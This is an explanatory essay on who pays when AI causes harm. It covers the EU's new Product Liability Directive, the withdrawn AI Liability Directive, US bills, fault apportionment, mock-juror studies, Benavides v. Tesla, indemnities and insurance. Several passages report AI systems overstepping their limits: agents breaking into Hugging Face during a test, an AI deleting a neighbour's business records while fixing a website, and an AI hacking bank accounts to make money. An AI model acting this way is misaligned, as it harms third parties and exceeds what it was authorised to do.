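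She has three years to sue from the date she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. According to the recitals, an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as one.

### Which countries have passed the law

EU directives take effect through national laws, which member states have to adopt by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 countries with less than four months to go. Germany's Bundestag has since passed its law on 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry published a draft, but on 4 December its government still had no bill before parliament. With those two changes, the survey looks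 like this:

| Last reported stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Most of these entries date from August, so other countries may have finished since. The Netherlands and Slovakia were among the furthest along. If a country such as France misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

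National laws will also differ, although the Directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. Finland's bill has no development-risk defence, while Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping it. Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, and Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows that. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time because the rules cover only new products. Until then, it will be hard to say how many heart attacks a triage tool must miss to count as defective.

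### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output.

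To use that second presumption, the patient would have had to show that someone had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the rating, and that the rating had led to her injury. The proposal gave failure to follow the instructions for use as an example of a breach by those who use high-risk systems, so she could have used the presumption against the clinic, whose manager ignored the manual. The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, helps her only against makers and suppliers. The proposal also covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination and some purely financial losses.

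The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive. In October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela instead emphasised the reluctance of national governments, telling the European Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover certain aspects of liability.

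The debate on 22 October divided the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. The centre-right is itself divided, since Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

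Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The Product Liability Directive already applies that principle to new AI products that injure people. Her point about testing identifies a gap, because the Directive does not make a manufacturer liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any sale. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says some members of Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses from such experiments.

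The AI Act, on which Kokalari relies, does not resolve this. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told the same outlet that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. The Commission has so far defended the withdrawal and has not announced a replacement.

### Proposals in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The EU draws a similar distinction between software and information.

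In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. It would let injured people and public authorities sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms to escape liability.

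The bill is less strict than the phrase "product liability" suggests, because its design and warning claims depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. The clinic's patient would have much of the same difficulty proving those claims as she would proving negligence. The claim for an unreasonably dangerous defect would help her more. The bill doesn't appear to have reached a vote in either chamber, and it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

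The law professor Gabriel Weil made a more radical proposal in 2024, aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He would treat training and deploying the most dangerous systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already imposes strict liability for such activities, like blasting with explosives, because they remain risky even when people take care.

Strict liability alone cannot deter a catastrophe so large that no developer could pay for it. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. The idea is to charge the developer for the catastrophic risk while it can still pay:

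Punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe / probability of the smaller accident

Suppose that deploying a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of a warning accident, in which an agent disables one hospital's computers and causes $5 million of damage. Punitive damages for the warning accident would have to be $100 million / 0.01, or $10 billion, for the developer's expected penalty before deployment to equal the risk it is imposing on everyone else.

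The logic is sound, but courts would struggle to apply it. They would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would award them without proof of either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual damages would satisfy the Constitution. Nine times $5 million is $45 million, less than half of one percent of what the formula requires. Developers might also try harder to hide their warning accidents.

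Weil's plan is still an academic proposal, and American courts do not appear to have adopted either half of it. The plan's argument about developers that cannot pay also applies to much smaller risks.

### Small firms, poor firms and new products

Kokalari's worry about European developers falling behind is a common objection to stricter liability. The strongest version is that a developer would have to compensate the patients its tool fails but would receive only a licence fee for those it saves, so a useful tool might never reach the market. Requiring a defect reduces this danger, because a developer is not liable for the remaining errors of a tool that is safe enough. The same rule applies to American and Chinese products sold in Europe, so European firms are at no special disadvantage in their home market. According to the recitals, legal certainty will encourage the adoption of AI. There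 is little direct evidence for either prediction yet. The Commission has to evaluate the Directive's costs and benefits by 9 December 2030.

Januschewsky, a developer about to release an email app, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that build software. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small firm that supplied a software component, but an injured person can still sue that firm for the full loss.

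Some firms cannot pay the full damages. If the firm in the first example has only €500,000, an accident will bankrupt it and leave the victim with the other half of the €1,000,000 loss. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost is 2% × €500,000 = €10,000 without the precaution and €6,000 + 1% × €500,000 = €11,000 with it, so the firm skips the precaution. Strict liability changes its behaviour only if it has more than €600,000 to lose.

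Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the whole loss at cost would charge €20,000 without the precaution and €10,000 with it, so the firm would again save €4,000 by being careful. This works only if the insurer can check that the firm took the precaution. An insurer can demand test results before it sells a policy, whereas the patient's lawyer has to ask for them after an injury. The Directive doesn't require developers to buy insurance, and some insurers exclude AI risks.

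A cap on damages would make premiums more predictable, and the 1985 directive let countries limit a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items. The new directive abolishes that option, with good reason, because a cap of €500,000 would change the firm's calculation exactly as having only €500,000 in assets would. A compensation fund could pay the victim the rest, but it would not make the firm take the precaution, so a regulator would have to require that separately.

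Sector-specific schemes can combine the two. Since the late 1980s, the United States has paid for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, whether or not the manufacturer was careless, while regulators decide which vaccines are safe enough to sell. The new Directive allows countries to set up funds for people who cannot recover compensation from anyone liable, preferably without public money. A small levy on each AI triage assessment could finance such a fund. The clinic's patient could then claim from it if the developer had gone bankrupt, but Germany would have to create the fund first.

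## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer, user and victim

Whichever legal route the clinic's patient takes, a court may hold more than one party liable and may find her partly at fault. Suppose the clinic is in the United States and a jury values her loss at $100,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic, whose manager chose quick mode, and 30% to the developer, which played down that mode's error rate. It assigns the remaining 10% to the patient because she waited for hours after her pain got worse, although the receptionist had told her to come back if it did. The clinic's 60% includes any carelessness by the receptionist and the nurse, for which it pays as their employer.

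Dividing fault among several parties, as these percentages do, is called apportionment. The rules for converting the percentages into the amount each party pays vary from state to state.

### One loss of $100,000 under different rules

One set of rules deals with the victim's own fault. Comparative negligence reduces her compensation by her share of the fault, so the patient can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that survives in Alabama and a few other places, any fault on her part, even 1%, defeats the claim. In England, "contributory negligence" now only reduces the damages. Many states use a compromise that bars the claim if the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. Where the bar is 50%, a victim with 49% of the fault recovers $51,000 and a victim with 50% recovers nothing.

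Other rules decide who bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant. If the developer pays it all, it can claim $60,000 back from the clinic, but this right is worthless if the clinic is bankrupt.

| Rules | Patient recovers if both can pay | Patient recovers if the clinic has no money |
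|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000, all from the developer |
| Contributory negligence, with either kind of liability | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, the patient bears the bankrupt clinic's $60,000, although her share of the fault was the smallest. Joint and several liability shifts that loss to the developer, which was also at fault, but this can be harsh. If the jury had assigned 1% of the fault to the developer and 89% to the clinic, the developer might still have to pay $90,000. Some states therefore make a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 51%.

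Under most of these rules, a few percentage points can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. Jurors have no formula for choosing them.

### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

A jury cannot give an AI system a share of the fault, but jurors may still think it deserves one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates where that blame goes. Its 199 participants, Americans recruited online, each judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000. In one case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot for feedback. The company trains its model on the file, strangers extract long passages, and the author loses a book deal. In another, a restaurant owner tells an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records from the server they share. The other two involve a scam with a cloned voice and a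 man who damages his kidneys by fasting on a friend's advice while following an AI's diet plan.

The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned a pair of apportionment rules and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

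In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Of the 389 individual judgments, 97 (25%) gave the AI some fault. One participant gave the AI 65% because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Blaming the AI was at most weakly related to seeing a mind in everyday AI systems, whereas some earlier experiments on anthropomorphism found correlations.

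Three participants started from the same division in the case of the novel, with 15% for the AI, and then removed the AI's share in three different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| First participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Second participant, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
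| Third participant, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

The last column assumes comparative negligence and defendants who can pay. The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion, which raised the victim's to 10 / (100 − 15), or about 12%. The third raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, and cut the deployer's by 10. Under the third verdict, the victim would recover $15,000 less than under the first. If liability were several and the user had no money, the victim would get only the deployer's share, which is $30,000 under the third verdict and $55,000 under the first.

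Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should take over all of the AI's share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). If proportional rescaling is acceptable, as with the second participant, only shifts beyond it count, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Both counts ignore very small changes.

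The 73% depends on the view that the deployer should absorb the AI's entire share of the fault, which the researchers use as a reference point without fully committing to it. That view fits a legal system that treats the AI like an employee. In a Pennsylvania case they cite, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's 45%, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But about a quarter of the 97 judgments concerned the voice-cloning and diet cases, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer did not cause the harm, so a juror has little reason to charge the deployer with the AI's share. The 27% is the safer estimate, and even by that estimate roughly one in four of these judgments left the victim or the user worse off than simple arithmetic would.

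The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing that the AI could not bear any, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts. All participants had a university degree and judged alone from a one-paragraph story, whereas a jury hears evidence and argues about it. Real jurors also never assign the AI a percentage and then take it back. Since one company both developed and deployed the AI in every case, the results can't show how jurors would divide fault between the clinic and the software company.

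### Whether jurors bend the facts to reach a result

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings once they know how the percentages affect compensation. For example, a sympathetic juror might lower a victim's share from 50% to 49% to save the claim. Such changes were rare. Among participants who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who learned only rules without a threshold.

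Some of the crossings look deliberate, though. One participant cut the victim's share from exactly 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything, on the assumption that the company had assured the user his data would be safe. That assurance was not in the case description. None of the participants who explained a crossing mentioned the rule or the money.

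Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these results that legislators could safely introduce joint and several liability when two or more parties unintentionally cause an indivisible harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes joint and several liability when more than one firm is liable for a defective product.

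In the third participant's verdict, the proposal would let the author collect the full $75,000 from the deployer if the user had no money. It would not restore the $15,000 he lost when his own share rose, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not help in the 23 judgments where blame shifted only to the victim. They also accept that it could burden small AI firms, but think stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm justify that burden.

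Their reassurance about jurors is weaker than it sounds. When they pooled the four rules that have a threshold, the share of outcomes on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points, an increase that chance alone would not easily explain. For the 51% threshold on its own, the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 14.9 points. An earlier study they cite found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar the claim.

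Where the law treats an AI's actions as the conduct of the company that deployed it, a simpler remedy might be to instruct jurors to do the same. This would address the inflated shares of both the victim and the user. The experiment did not test such an instruction, but adding one sentence to its second phase could test it.

### How a developer's presence changes the user's blame

The list of parties in front of a juror can matter as much as the rules. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which a man asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and it hacks bank accounts without his asking for anything illegal. A second group read a longer version, in which the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100:

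| | User, no developer in the story | User, with developer | AI, no developer in the story | AI, with developer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | 50.9 | 38.1 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Deserves blame | 49.7 | 36.4 | 73.8 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

The user's ratings fell by about 13 points when the story included the developer. Participants rated each party separately instead of dividing a total of 100%, so they could blame the developer without lowering the user's rating. The longer story also gave them a new reason to blame the user, since he left the AI running unsupervised while he went shopping. The drop might have been larger without that detail.

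Carro and Lagnado emphasise that the developer's presence reduced ratings of the user but not of the AI. Their data support the claim about the user better than the claim about the AI, whose ratings also fell slightly. The two falls did not differ significantly for causation or blame. The result for the user is itself fairly fragile, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.044, and it depended on his innocence. When he had explicitly told the AI to break into the bank, introducing a careless developer did not significantly change ratings of how much he had caused the harm or deserved blame.

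In the clinic's case, this suggests that a nurse or receptionist has a lot to gain if the jury hears what the developer failed to test. A jury that hears mainly about the staff may divide fault differently from one that also sees the developer's test reports, even when the law and the facts are the same.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the loss from a fatal car crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, while his foot on the accelerator overrode the cruise control. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

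The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its own share of these sums, as under several liability:

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
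| Total compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67% share of the $129 million in compensation comes to about $86 million, more than almost any driver could pay. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would have been responsible for the full $129 million.

The jury's split of fault determined less than a fifth of Tesla's bill. The rest was punitive damages, which punish one defendant and which the jury did not divide. The split might still reduce them, however. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages left after the reduction for fault. That cap would be 3 × $42.57 million, or about $128 million, reducing the total to about $170 million. A cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which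 is more than the jury awarded in punitive damages. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which would make the total about $85 million.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla the same day. The appeal appears to be still pending, based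 on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

In one of those briefs, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, notes that the plaintiffs' case rested entirely on strict liability. To set the percentages, the jury therefore had to weigh a driver's carelessness against a product defect, though the two have no common measure. The foundation argues against punitive damages because they require a high degree of fault, while strict liability requires none. But it acknowledges that Florida courts sometimes allow both in the same case if there is separate and convincing proof of outrageous conduct. One of the main disputes on appeal is whether the plaintiffs supplied that proof.

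### Could Tesla have prevented the crash?

The plaintiffs named three features the car lacked: software to block Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, and brakes that responded to obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these was customary in the industry in 2019 and that buyers did not expect them. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for nonexistent threats and cause rear-end collisions.

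The danger of phantom braking is a serious objection to the third feature but is irrelevant to the other two. Following industry custom does not always protect a defendant.

Tesla's better argument is about causation. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. If the car had refused to engage Autopilot, he might have reached for the phone anyway, or he might have left it on the floor, knowing that nothing else was steering. The jury had to decide what he would have done, and the car's data cannot show that.

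McGee could easily have prevented the deadly crash by looking up. Tesla could not make him look up, but it could change what happened when he and thousands of other drivers did not. Assigning some fault to each therefore seems reasonable, even if 33% is only one of many defensible figures for Tesla's share. The $200 million is harder to justify on this ground, because the 33% already partly reflects Tesla's power to prevent the crash.

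### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

A 2026 Colorado law, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, addresses how to divide responsibility between the company that built a system and a different company that used it. That question did not arise in the experiments or in *Benavides*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, section 6-1-1707 applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law when a covered automated system materially influenced a "consequential decision" about someone. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

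Suppose the triage tool underrates heart attacks in women, the patient brings a discrimination claim in Colorado, and the rule covers her case. The developer trained the tool mostly on men's records, and the clinic ignored a warning about the problem. If the developer's relative fault is 70% and the clinic's is 30%, the developer pays $70,000 of a $100,000 loss and the clinic pays $30,000. Neither can avoid its share by pointing to the other's role in building the model or making the decision.

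The rule is narrow. If the patient complained only that the clinic used the wrong mode, she would have an ordinary negligence claim and this section would not apply. A formula for relative fault also does not settle what happens when one of the two companies cannot pay.

### How a contract can reverse the jury's division

Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment partly because companies can settle it by contract, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the clinic's licence requires it to indemnify the developer for claims arising from use of the tool, the clinic must cover the $30,000 the jury assigned to the developer. The clinic, 60% at fault, then bears $90,000 of the loss, and the developer, 30% at fault, bears none.

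An indemnity does not bind the patient, who never signed the licence. She can still collect from the developer, which then has to recover the money from the clinic. Some courts also refuse to enforce a promise to cover losses from another party's own negligence unless the wording is very clear.

A developer can also indemnify a clinic, but a cap often limits how much the clinic recovers. Suppose the developer promises to cover losses from faults in its software, up to one year's licence fees of $12,000. If a hidden fault costs the clinic $60,000, the clinic must bear the remaining $48,000, even though only the developer could have repaired the fault.

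Customer terms can have the same effect on a user. A bank that lets AI agents operate customers' accounts might specify that every payment an agent makes counts as the customer's instruction. If an agent then sends $100,000 to the wrong supplier, the bank can use that term as a defence to the customer's claim, unless consumer law overrides it. The customer would have to seek compensation from the agent's developer, whose terms probably limit its liability too.

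A clause that moves the entire loss to the customer makes some sense when the customer gave the agent unlimited access and ignored a setting for maximum payments, but much less if the bank offered no such setting. The bank can see that a payment is ten times larger than any before it and can hold it until the customer confirms. The clause removes much of the bank's financial reason to build that check.

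### When the insurer excludes AI

Insurance can shift the loss again. If the clinic's policy covers the claim, the insurer pays the $90,000 and recovers it through premiums from many clinics. But since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of adding standard clauses to general liability policies, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A clinic's malpractice policy is separate, so the clinic has to check both to know whether it is covered.

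An exclusion does not change who is liable, only whether that party can pay. The table follows the same $100,000 through the possible arrangements, using the jury's original 10%, 60% and 30%:

| Arrangement | Patient bears | Clinic bears | Developer bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its own share | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| The clinic indemnifies the developer | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
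| The clinic's insurer covers its liability and the indemnity | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| The policy excludes AI, the clinic has no money, and liability is several | $70,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| The policy excludes AI, the clinic has no money, and liability is joint and several | $10,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |

The jury's findings are the same in all five rows, but the patient's loss ranges from $10,000 to $70,000 and the developer's from nothing to $90,000. Anyone judging whether the right parties bore the loss therefore has to read the licence and the insurance policies as well as the verdict.

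The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. By that standard, several liability with a clinic that cannot pay is the worst arrangement in the table, because it leaves most of the loss with the patient, who could do least to prevent the harm.

The indemnity is harder to judge because its fairness depends on what went wrong. If the manager chose quick mode against a clear warning, the clinic could have avoided the harm by accepting fewer appointments, and it is reasonable for the clinic to bear most of the loss. If the cause was a fault that only the developer's test results revealed, the same clause makes the clinic pay for something it could not have discovered. A better clause would make each company cover the faults that it alone could have found and corrected. A clinic too small to negotiate such a clause could look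 for a different supplier or buy insurance that names the tool.
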